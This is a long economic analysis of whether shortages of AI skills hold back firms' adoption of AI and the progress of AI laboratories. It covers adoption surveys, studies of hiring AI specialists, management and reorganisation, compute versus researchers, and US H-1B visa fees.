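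Ferrando and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of firms, but they add up to 101%. If most firms gave two reasons, as the question invited them to, shares of firms would add up to nearly 200%. The percentages are therefore probably shares of all the reasons given, in which case up to half of firms could have named skills. The ranking stays the same, but comparing this 25% with Eurostat's 70% doesn't show that skills matter less in the central bank's survey.

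Here too, most of the firms asked about barriers already used AI to some extent (2,914 of 4,614), and the interviewers asked them why they didn't use it more. A firm that uses AI even in one department is unlikely to say that AI is useless to it. The survey counts even very infrequent or experimental use, which is why its figure for euro-area firms is about 70% when the American figure is 18%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, likewise found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI.

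Cost varies in rank more than any other barrier. It comes first in an OECD survey of employers published in 2023, which Pearson (2025) summarises on a slide in *Reaping and sharing the benefits of AI in the workforce*. High costs were a barrier for 55% of employers, lack of skills for 42%, doubts about the technology for 32% and regulation for 22%, though the slide's heading calls skills a key barrier and leaves out cost. The central bank's only answer option about cost was "AI costs exceed expected benefits", which is a much stronger statement than "high costs" because a firm can find AI expensive and still think it worth the money. Prices may also have mattered more in 2023, when fewer firms could try AI through an ordinary software subscription.

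Money and skills are hard to separate. An employer that cannot afford a machine-learning engineer might tick "high costs", "lack of skills" or both. In the OECD's 2026 survey of small and medium-sized firms, 39% named maintenance costs and 38% a lack of time for training as obstacles to using digital tools in general, not only AI (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026, *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*). The lack of training time is a skill gap, but one the firm could close if it could spare staff for a few days.

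The sample in that survey is also weak. Online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten passed the questionnaire to the businesses that use them, and 2,018 replied, 1,376 of them in Japan. Bianchini and colleagues then weighted the 12 countries equally, so the 23 replies from the United States count as much as all those from Japan. They warn that the results do not represent small firms in general.

| Survey | Who gave reasons | Skills or expertise | Most common reason |
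|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, in City AM | British organisations, number not given | 49% | Skills |
| Eurostat, in AI Council at BCCI | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | 70% (7.8% of all firms) | Expertise |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro-area firms with little or no AI use | 25%, probably of all reasons given | Skills |
| OECD, in Pearson | Employers | 42% | High costs, 55% |
| US Census Bureau, in Smith | North Carolina firms with no plans for AI | 6% (3.4% of all firms) | Not applicable, 63% |

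In surveys where most respondents have used AI or seriously considered it, firms name a lack of skills as the main obstacle. In other surveys, firms usually say that AI is not relevant to their business. The official surveys are more reliable than the commercial ones, but no single ranking of obstacles applies to all firms, because firms at different stages of adopting AI face different problems.

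### Does "not applicable" hide a skill gap?

A firm has to know something about AI before it can judge whether AI applies to it. The owner of a roofing company may think of robots that repair roofs, but not of a chatbot that drafts quotes and chases unpaid bills. If so, an owner who answers "not applicable" lacks AI literacy, and the surveys miss the largest skill gap because the people who have it cannot report it.

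A few such owners would be enough to change the findings. Out of 1,000 firms in North Carolina, about 355 have no plans for AI and say it is not applicable to them. If one in ten of those is mistaken about that, that is about 36 firms, slightly more than the number that cite a lack of skilled staff.

There is some evidence that such mistakes happen. In North Carolina, 23.2% of businesses report that their employees use AI for work, but only 18.9% report using it as a business. So in at least 4% of firms, staff use AI for work but the firm doesn't report using it as a business. Employees also seem to see a need for training that some managers don't. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that about half of workers in a euro-area study would be encouraged by better training and a better understanding of what AI is useful for. Roughly half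 of firms planned no investment in AI training, which the researchers attributed partly to managers' lack of interest.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial inside the central bank's survey. Firms first guessed what share of similar firms in their country had invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, and the average shortfall was about 18 percentage points. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true figure. Those firms planned AI investment rates nearly 2 percentage points higher than the others did, a large change when the average firm planned to put 9% of its investment into AI. The information raised planned investment without any change in the firms' skills. The new plans may not be better, though, because Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fear of missing out played a part, and a firm that copies its rivals hasn't necessarily found a use for AI. The result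 also concerns planned investment, which may differ from what firms actually spend.

Other results count against the idea that firms call AI useless out of ignorance. In the central bank's survey, firms less than five years old were the most likely of any age group to say that AI was not useful (23%) or that they distrusted its results (21%). Many of these firms started after ChatGPT appeared, and they include more heavy users of AI than slightly older firms do. The comparison is imperfect because young firms have few old computer systems to complain about, which raises the share of every other reason. But distrust was also highest, at 23%, among information technology and research firms, whose staff presumably know AI well.

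Some businesses have little use for AI at present. Garcia Luna points out that automation pays off for repetitive work, and that large firms have more of it, such as thousands of customer inquiries or invoices. This fits the central bank's finding that "not useful" made up 23% of the answers from firms with fewer than ten employees and 8% of those from firms with more than 250.

The share of "not applicable" answers seems to be falling. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was 80.9% nationally in the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, in 2023 and 2024. The 63% in North Carolina two years later suggests that many firms have changed their minds, but some of the drop may come from a change of wording. Until November 2025, the Bureau's main question was about AI used "in producing goods or services"; it now covers any business function.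 Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents thought the old question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services.

AI use has kept rising under the new wording, from 17.3% of American firms in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Better tools could explain the rise just as well as better-informed managers could. A firm may have been right in January to say that AI was not applicable, even if that was no longer true by October.

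The hidden skills gap is therefore probably real, but nobody has measured it. Counting every "not applicable" as a sign of missing skills would be a mistake, because then no answer could count against the shortage argument. Where the gap exists, it is a lack of AI literacy, which more AI specialists would not fix. An afternoon with another roofer who uses AI would probably help the roofer more than a specialist would.

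## Would more skilled people speed up adoption and growth?

Surveys record what firms believe is holding them back, and firms can be wrong. A better test is whether firms that had easier access to AI specialists by chance used more AI and grew faster than others. No one has assigned machine-learning engineers to firms at random, but *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses something close to random assignment, the universities from which American companies happened to recruit.

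### Recruiting from the right university

Babina and colleagues first counted the AI specialists at each company. They used 180 million job advertisements to identify AI-related skills. For example, 90% of the advertisements that ask for TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, also mention a core AI skill such as machine learning, compared with 0.3% of those that ask for Microsoft Office. They then searched a database of about 535 million résumés for the 67 terms most closely associated with AI. They counted a person as an AI worker if any of these terms appeared in the person's job title, job description, patents, publications or awards. By this measure, AI workers rose from 0.04% of staff at listed American companies in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018.

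The main comparison covers 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector and looks at how much each changed between 2010 and 2018:

$$\Delta \ln Y_i = \beta\,\Delta AI_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the sales or employment of company $i$, and $\Delta AI_i$ is the change in AI workers' share of its staff, measured in standard deviations. $X_i$ stands for its sector and its characteristics in 2010, such as size, age, cash and local labour market. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers was associated with 19.5% more sales over the eight years, or about 2% a year, and 18.1% more employment. The median listed company added no AI staff, so a standard deviation is hard to picture here. The quarter of companies that added the most AI staff increased their sales by 31% more than the others did.

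Growing companies hire more people of every kind, so these figures could mean that growth led to AI hiring, not the reverse. Babina and colleagues found that companies that added AI staff had not been growing faster beforehand, and that their sales began to grow faster only two to three years afterwards. That makes it less likely that growth caused the hiring, but something else, such as an ambitious new chief executive, might have caused both.

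Companies recruit from the same few universities year after year. On average, 18% of a company's new graduates come from a single university and 44% from five. Few companies outside the technology sector can have chosen those universities for their AI research before 2010, because commercial interest in AI only took off around 2012. Some of these universities, such as Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland, happened to be strong in AI research. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of their graduates who went into AI jobs tripled to about 1.5%, while at other universities it stayed below 0.5%. Companies that already recruited at the universities strong in AI therefore gained easier access to AI specialists.

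Each company therefore gets a score for its exposure to these universities:

$$IV_i = \sum_u s_{iu}\,S_u$$

$s_{iu}$ is the share of the company's science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from university $u$, and $S_u$ is 1 if that university was already strong in AI research and 0 otherwise. If 40% of one insurer's scientists and engineers came from such universities and 10% of another's did, their scores are 0.4 and 0.1. Economists call such a score an instrumental variable. The score should affect a company's growth only by changing how many AI specialists the company employs, so Babina and colleagues hold constant how much each company recruited from top-ranked universities and from those strong in computer science generally.

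Companies with one standard deviation more exposure increased their AI staff by 0.46 standard deviations more. Counting only the AI hiring that this exposure explains, one standard deviation more AI staff raised sales by about 32% and employment by 33%. The margin of error on the sales figure runs from roughly 2% to 60%, which includes the original 19.5%. The sales figure is therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

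The link between exposure and hiring matters more to the shortage argument than the sales figure. The universities that a company's older staff had attended made a considerable difference to its AI hiring. They would have made little difference if companies could have hired all the AI specialists they wanted at the going rate, which suggests that supply limited AI hiring in the 2010s. But an engineer who had studied at Carnegie Mellon was probably also more likely to hear about deep learning in 2012 and to persuade the board to try it. If so, the link arose partly because such engineers made their companies want AI specialists, and having more specialists on the market would have had less effect.

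### Bigger companies, but not more productive ones

Some companies can grow faster without the economy growing faster. In the study, sales and staff rose at about the same rate, so sales per worker hardly changed. Costs rose as well, and total factor productivity, the output a company gets from a given amount of labour and capital, did not improve. The companies seem to have grown by bringing out new products. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff went with about 13% more trademarks and 23% more product patents, but no increase in patents on production methods. If most people who want a job already have one, growing companies must take their extra workers from other employers. Unless those workers produce more in their new jobs, total output barely changes.

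The study also compares companies with one another. A graduate who joined the well-connected insurer might otherwise have joined its rival, so the study shows what happens when one company gets better access to specialists than another, not what would happen if a country trained more of them. Babina and colleagues did find that whole industries with more AI staff grew faster, which suggests that the gains did not come entirely at the expense of direct competitors. But that result is a correlation, because it does not use companies' links to universities to separate cause from effect.

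The smallest third of companies gained no sales from more AI staff, while sales rose 18% in the middle third and 20% in the largest. Babina and colleagues suggest that large companies benefit because they have more data for their specialists to train models on. They also warn against reading the 2% a year as the return on hiring AI workers without changing anything else.

The results are hard to apply today mainly because the data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. A company that wanted AI then usually had to build it, but now it can rent a general-purpose model by the month. The study measures a firm's use of AI by its specialist staff, so an accounting firm that gave everyone a chatbot but employed no AI specialists would count as having no AI. Babina and colleagues did search the résumés for about a hundred bought-in AI products, such as IBM Watson, and including them made little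 difference, but those products were much narrower than today's. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, find that start-ups now expand "knowledge work" without large teams of knowledge workers, mainly by building AI into what they sell. The study of the 2010s probably overstates how many AI specialists a firm now needs to start using AI, although it may still be a fair guide for firms that build their own systems.

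### European industries since 2021

More recently, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Eurostat survey to compare 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. They tested whether an industry's skills and management before the period predicted how many of its firms went on to use AI. They allowed for fixed differences between countries and between industries, so that Denmark's general enthusiasm for AI, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of skills or management in Danish construction firms.

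Stronger skills and management both went with more AI use. The measure of skills combines the share of firms that train staff in information and communication technology (ICT), the share that employ ICT specialists, the share that do both, and investment in training. The measure of management is "organisational capital", which mostly reflects investment in managerial skills. The table gives the change in AI use, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

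| | Firms using no AI, 2021–2025 | Firms using three or more kinds, 2021–2025 | Firms using no AI, 2025 only | Firms using three or more kinds, 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT training and expertise | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.22 | +0.24 |
| Organisational capital | −0.08 | +0.18 | −0.21 | +0.47 |

Over the whole period, ICT skills matter more than management for whether firms use AI at all. In 2025, the two matter about equally for that, and management matters roughly twice as much as ICT skills for wide use. However, the 2025 figures rest on only 350 observations, and Cette and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the change is real. They also count a firm with an ordinary IT department the same as one with a machine-learning engineer, so the result supports training in basic technology as much as training in AI.

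Cette and colleagues also tested the obstacles that firms report. Complaints about a lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible systems and AI not being useful rise and fall together so closely that the regressions cannot separate them. Combined into one measure of "mismatch", they are associated with less use of AI, and in 2025 no other group of obstacles was. In earlier years, the obstacles that mattered were cost and worries about law, ethics and privacy. Cette and colleagues conclude that the binding constraint has shifted to expertise, data and compatible systems. That may be right, but the result does not prove that expertise is the constraint, since bad data would produce the same result. Part of the link may also come from the survey's design, because Eurostat stops asking firms about obstacles once they start using AI.

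Cause and effect could also run the other way. Cette and colleagues warn that growing use of AI may create skill bottlenecks, and so more complaints about them. Their results changed little when they replaced each industry's complaints with those of the same industry in other countries, but they say their methods reduce the problem without eliminating it. The skills measure also has a weakness, because a telecoms company that expected to automate heavily may have hired its ICT specialists early for that reason.

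### Managers and the cost of reorganising

The figures for organisational capital support a rival explanation, that firms have enough technical skill but are slow to change how they work. In a study of American factories in 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that AI lowered productivity and profits at first and brought gains only later. Half-finished goods piled up while factories adjusted. The losses fell mainly on older businesses, which have more established routines to disrupt. A skilled engineer might shorten this period, but the factory would still have to rearrange its production line. Consistent with this, Cette and colleagues report that industries with high staff turnover use less AI in countries with strict hiring and firing rules, which make it harder to move people around.

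Managers also influence whether employees use AI that is already available. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries and found that 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. Differences in workers' age and education, and in the mix of occupations, industries and firm sizes, account for 55% of the gap. Whether employers encourage workers to use AI accounts for nearly all of the rest. Encouragement and access to tools strongly predicted whether a worker used AI, but being offered training did not.

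That result casts doubt on training as the answer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Employers tend to encourage AI where it is useful, so encouragement may partly reflect how useful AI already is. They may also send their most reluctant staff on courses, which would hide any benefit of the training. Bick and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Employees seemed to judge whether there was a strategy more by their own manager's behaviour, particularly the feedback they got, than by formal announcements. But the 27-point figure comes mainly from comparing different people, and those who use AI every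 day are also more likely to have read the company's AI policy, which could produce much of the gap. Makridis also followed the same people over time to study the effects of AI use, and found that frequent use went with higher engagement at work when the strategy was clear.

Managers may hold AI back on purpose. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain each watched one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, one summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. The video about productivity had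 no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed that AI raises productivity, but it made managers whose teams used little AI more willing to promote AI.

Merritt and colleagues measured intentions minutes after the video, and a manager's alarm may fade within a day. Still, a manager who fears for the team's jobs has a reason to adopt AI slowly, and a larger supply of engineers would not remove it. The managers also planned to hire fewer people after hearing about job losses, so they were not simply protecting jobs. They may have reacted to uncertainty by putting off all kinds of decisions.

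### Knowing where to use it

The best evidence that technical skill is not the only limit comes from an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, described in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). All the firms received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A random selection also saw case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The two groups therefore differed in what they knew about possible uses of AI.

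The firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower than the other group's, and they did not want to hire more people. One start-up with no technical staff built a system that classified goods, checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

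The revenue figure is an average, and the gains came mostly from the top tenth of firms, so a typical start-up is unlikely to double its revenue by reading case studies. As an invented example, take two groups of 100 start-ups, in each of which 90 firms earn $1,000. The other ten earn $20,000 each in the first group and $46,000 each in the second. The second group earns 1.9 times as much in total, but 90 of its firms are no better off.

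The paper calls the obstacle the "mapping problem", the difficulty of discovering where AI creates value in a firm's work. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard goes further and says that the ultimate obstacle is neither the cost of the technology nor a lack of skills. The experiment cannot show that, because every firm got technical training. It shows that the case studies helped firms that also had this training, but not how they would have worked without it.

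The mapping problem may also be a skill gap, like that of the roofer who sees no use for a chatbot. The organisers narrowed it in a few weeks with examples, so one could fairly call the experiment a successful trial of a particular kind of training. The experiment does count against the narrower claim that firms need more AI specialists before they can get more out of AI, because the firms that did better had no more specialists than the others. It is uncertain how far this applies to established firms. A founder with five employees can redesign the whole company quickly, but an insurer with 5,000 may need three years to make the changes, even if it knows exactly where AI would help.

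### When specialists change jobs

A country can also get more from the specialists it already has if they take what they know from one employer to the next. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, followed AI workers between American companies from 2010 to 2023. They scored each listed company by how much AI its new specialists' previous employers did. If a bank hires three specialists from a retailer where 2% of staff work on AI and one from a software firm where 10% do, its score is

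$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 4\%$$

Doubling a company's score goes with only about 0.35% more sales for the same labour, capital and materials. Wang and colleagues describe this effect as two to three times as large as the equivalent for ordinary IT workers, after adjusting for there being only about a tenth as many AI workers. The link may arise partly because better companies attract specialists from better employers. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. The estimated effect was also positive, but so much larger that they draw no conclusion about its size.

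The gain came mainly from hiring people who had worked at firms that experimented a lot or had flat hierarchies. Wang and colleagues argue that specialists at such firms see how AI behaves in real use, and so have more to pass on. The evidence on hierarchy is doubtful because they define flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, which is largely a measure of size. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The result may therefore only mean that hiring from big companies helps. The measure of experimentation, the share of staff who build prototypes or run controlled tests, does not have this flaw, but the effect of experimentation disappears when the regression includes both measures.

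If Wang and colleagues are right about experience, it makes sense that British employers find senior posts so hard to fill. Becker's poaching problem would then apply to on-the-job experience as well as to courses.

Most AI specialists who change employer go to a small number of firms. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced moves within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of hiring firms took 55.8% of the AI workers who changed employer in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The share for other workers stayed at around 83%, so AI hiring is still somewhat less concentrated than other hiring, but the gap has narrowed. The leading firms also change more often in AI. In the United States, about 27% of the firms at the centre of the network of AI workers' moves lost that position each year,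 compared with under 10% in the network for other workers. If newly trained specialists make similar moves, most will join companies that already hire many specialists. Smaller firms would benefit mainly if the extra supply lowered specialists' pay, or if the large companies turned their work into products that a small firm could rent.

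## What limits the building of AI: researchers, computing power or electricians?

The companies in the previous sections mostly use AI that others have built. The laboratories that build it also compete hard for skilled people, but they need vast computing power (usually called compute) and data centres to house the chips too. An extra researcher adds little if no chips are free to test their ideas, and chips are useless until someone connects them to a power supply.

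### What researchers said in 2022

People who argue that talent matters more than compute often cite a survey published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which concluded that "in some ways, talent is more important than compute". *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% of the AI researchers who replied to the survey rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute.

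Most people would call skill important to their own best work, though, even if something else limited how much they could do. Gelles and colleagues also asked what researchers would buy first if their budget doubled, which is a more direct test of what limits their work. About 52% would hire researchers or engineers, roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Researchers also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute. Even so, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute.

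The survey is a poor guide to the leading laboratories. Two-thirds of those who completed it were academics, and only 120 worked in industry. About 530 of the roughly 31,000 people on its contact lists answered at least part of it. The heaviest users of computing power were more worried about getting enough of it than other respondents, and more often put it first in their budgets. Gelles and colleagues collected the answers in mid-2022, before ChatGPT and the spending that followed it.

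### Where the money goes now

AI laboratories now spend more on chips than on people. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reconstructed the accounts of three companies from press reports and stock-market filings. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that went public in January 2026.

| Spending in 2025, $ million | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
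|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | At most 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
| Compute as a share of all spending | 70% | 57% | 62% |

The staff figure for Anthropic covers all spending other than compute, so it also includes costs such as offices and marketing. The imbalance between compute and staff spending has probably grown since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as it spent on everything in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while staff numbers at the frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

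In the spring of 2026, AI laboratories could not buy all the compute they wanted, which is better evidence that compute is the constraint than the size of their bills. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed its video generator Sora partly to free up chips, that Anthropic limited use during peak weekday hours, and that Google restricted free access to Gemini 3. These limits applied to customers, but most of the same chips can also run experiments, so the shortage affects research too.

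### Can researchers replace chips?

Whether more researchers would speed up AI depends on how well researchers and compute can stand in for each other. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $K$ is compute for research, $L$ is the work of researchers and $F$ is total research effort. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for scarce chips with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute.

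Take a laboratory with one unit of each, so that its research effort is also 1, and change only the number of researchers:

| Researchers | Research effort if $\sigma = 0.5$ | Research effort if $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| The same number | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 30 |

If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double the laboratory's output, because they end up waiting for chips. If $\sigma$ is 2, output keeps growing as researchers are added. Both values are plausible. Clever researchers can save computing power by testing ideas on small models or choosing their experiments better, but some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and only running the large experiment reveals which.

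Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure $\sigma$ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories use 2% more compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to a researcher, $\sigma$ is about 2. Their simpler version gave 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

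Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of chips. If a flagship model takes ten times as much compute as the last one, a laboratory needs ten times as much research compute to run the same number of experiments near that size. Experiments have therefore become more expensive relative to researchers, because models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

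The two versions use the same 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, but give opposite results, and neither is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By their own account, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate has to come from changes in headcount and pay. The first estimate falls to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make researchers and compute mild complements instead of substitutes.

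The one-third figure may also be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments the other 90%. Using the wrong ratio could change the two estimates of $\sigma$ only if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the newer paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute teams receive, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both.

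Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked a group of AI researchers about a scenario with highly capable AI, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. This supports the second version, though the researchers were judging an imagined future.

For small changes, $\sigma$ hardly matters. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the cost. At Anthropic in 2025, staff made up at most 41% of the combined bill for staff and research compute, so 10% more researchers would have added at most about 4% to research effort, and 10% more compute at least about 6%. The benefit of extra compute is larger if the laboratory can't get all the chips it wants at the going price. Extra researchers therefore help, but probably less than the same percentage increase in compute.

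Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether laboratories short of compute can make up for it with talent. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. The success of Chinese laboratories does not by itself show that skilled people can replace chips, because laboratories can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* notes that newer laboratories such as DeepSeek and Thinking Machines claim talent as their advantage, but laboratories with fewer chips have reason to claim this whether or not it is true.

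### How much of the research AI already does

AI now supplies some of the labour, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures on its effect. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives a figure of roughly 4 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

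Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an engineer with an AI assistant may write 800 lines where 100 would do. People are also bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them. Cunningham and colleagues say the size of the measured gains is hard to interpret, but the upward trend is clear. In benchmark tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software run better, but they still fail most of the complex debugging problems.

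Suppose the fourfold figure is right and AI has in effect given the laboratory four times as many researchers. In the example above, with compute unchanged, research effort would rise by 60% if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 125% if it is 2. Both gains are large but well below the 300% one might expect from "four times as productive".

People could also remain the constraint on tasks that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a long list of required tasks, some of which only humans can do. If AI made 90% of a project's work instantaneous and people still had to do the other 10%, the project would go at most ten times as fast. Researchers who are good at choosing which ideas to try would then become more valuable as AI took over the coding. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it cannot show whether chips or people would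 run short first.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own development without more staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For AI to speed up its own development in this way, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. That figure has been rising and is based partly on engineers' own reports, but it suggests that progress still depends on the laboratories adding people and chips.

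### The bidding for frontier researchers

Laboratories have offered individual researchers more than most companies are worth, even though computing power matters so much. Neuron Makers' *The Frontier · 2025* collects press reports of offers above $100 million, a package of about $300 million over four years, and one of about $1.5 billion that the researcher turned down. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Contracts are private, and reported totals often include shares that a researcher receives only after staying for years or meeting targets.

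Neuron Makers concludes that the bottleneck has moved "from the data center to the org chart", but researchers' pay appears to be high partly because the laboratories have so much compute. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year on compute. A laboratory of that size would recover the researcher's pay if their ideas made its compute even 0.2% more effective. An equally talented researcher at a university with a few dozen chips could not produce gains worth nearly as much. Pay would probably fall if the laboratories had less compute.

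High pay mostly moves frontier researchers from one employer to another, as it does experienced engineers. So AI as a whole gains only if the researchers are more productive in the new job or if their pay attracts others to the field. The offers are good evidence that a few people are scarce, but we can infer little from them about how many more ordinary machine-learning engineers the laboratories need.

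### Visas and the movement of researchers

A country can add researchers faster by admitting them than by training them. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. American institutions employed slightly more of these researchers from China than from the United States. The share working in China had risen from 11% in 2019, mainly because more of the country's graduates stayed. Those who had already left seem to have stayed abroad. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one.

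In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main American work visa for graduates. A federal judge voided the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling and found that the government was unlikely to win (JURIST, *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*, 2026). On 18 September Trump extended the fee to 21 September 2027 while the courts were still blocking it (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). In another case, a judge decided that the president did have the power to charge the fee. The law firm Littler reports that this case is also under appeal.

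Even if the government wins, the fee would barely affect frontier researchers. Many of them studied in the United States, and Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, explains that the fee applies only to people coming from abroad, not to foreign students already in the country who switch to an H-1B. A laboratory that offers $75 million a year will pay another $100,000. The fee would matter more to ordinary employers. Spread over the visa's initial three years, it adds about 19% to the annual cost of an engineer on $180,000, roughly equal to the higher estimates of the pay premium for AI skills. Start-ups, universities and small institutes that test AI for safety would have the most trouble paying it.

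Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a reported 92% fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which coincided with the fee. The fee may not be the main cause, because the government also now favours better-paid jobs in the visa lottery. The fall could help AI companies, because Congress caps most new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. As long as enough applicants remain to fill the cap, fewer registrations by outsourcing firms give other applicants a better chance.

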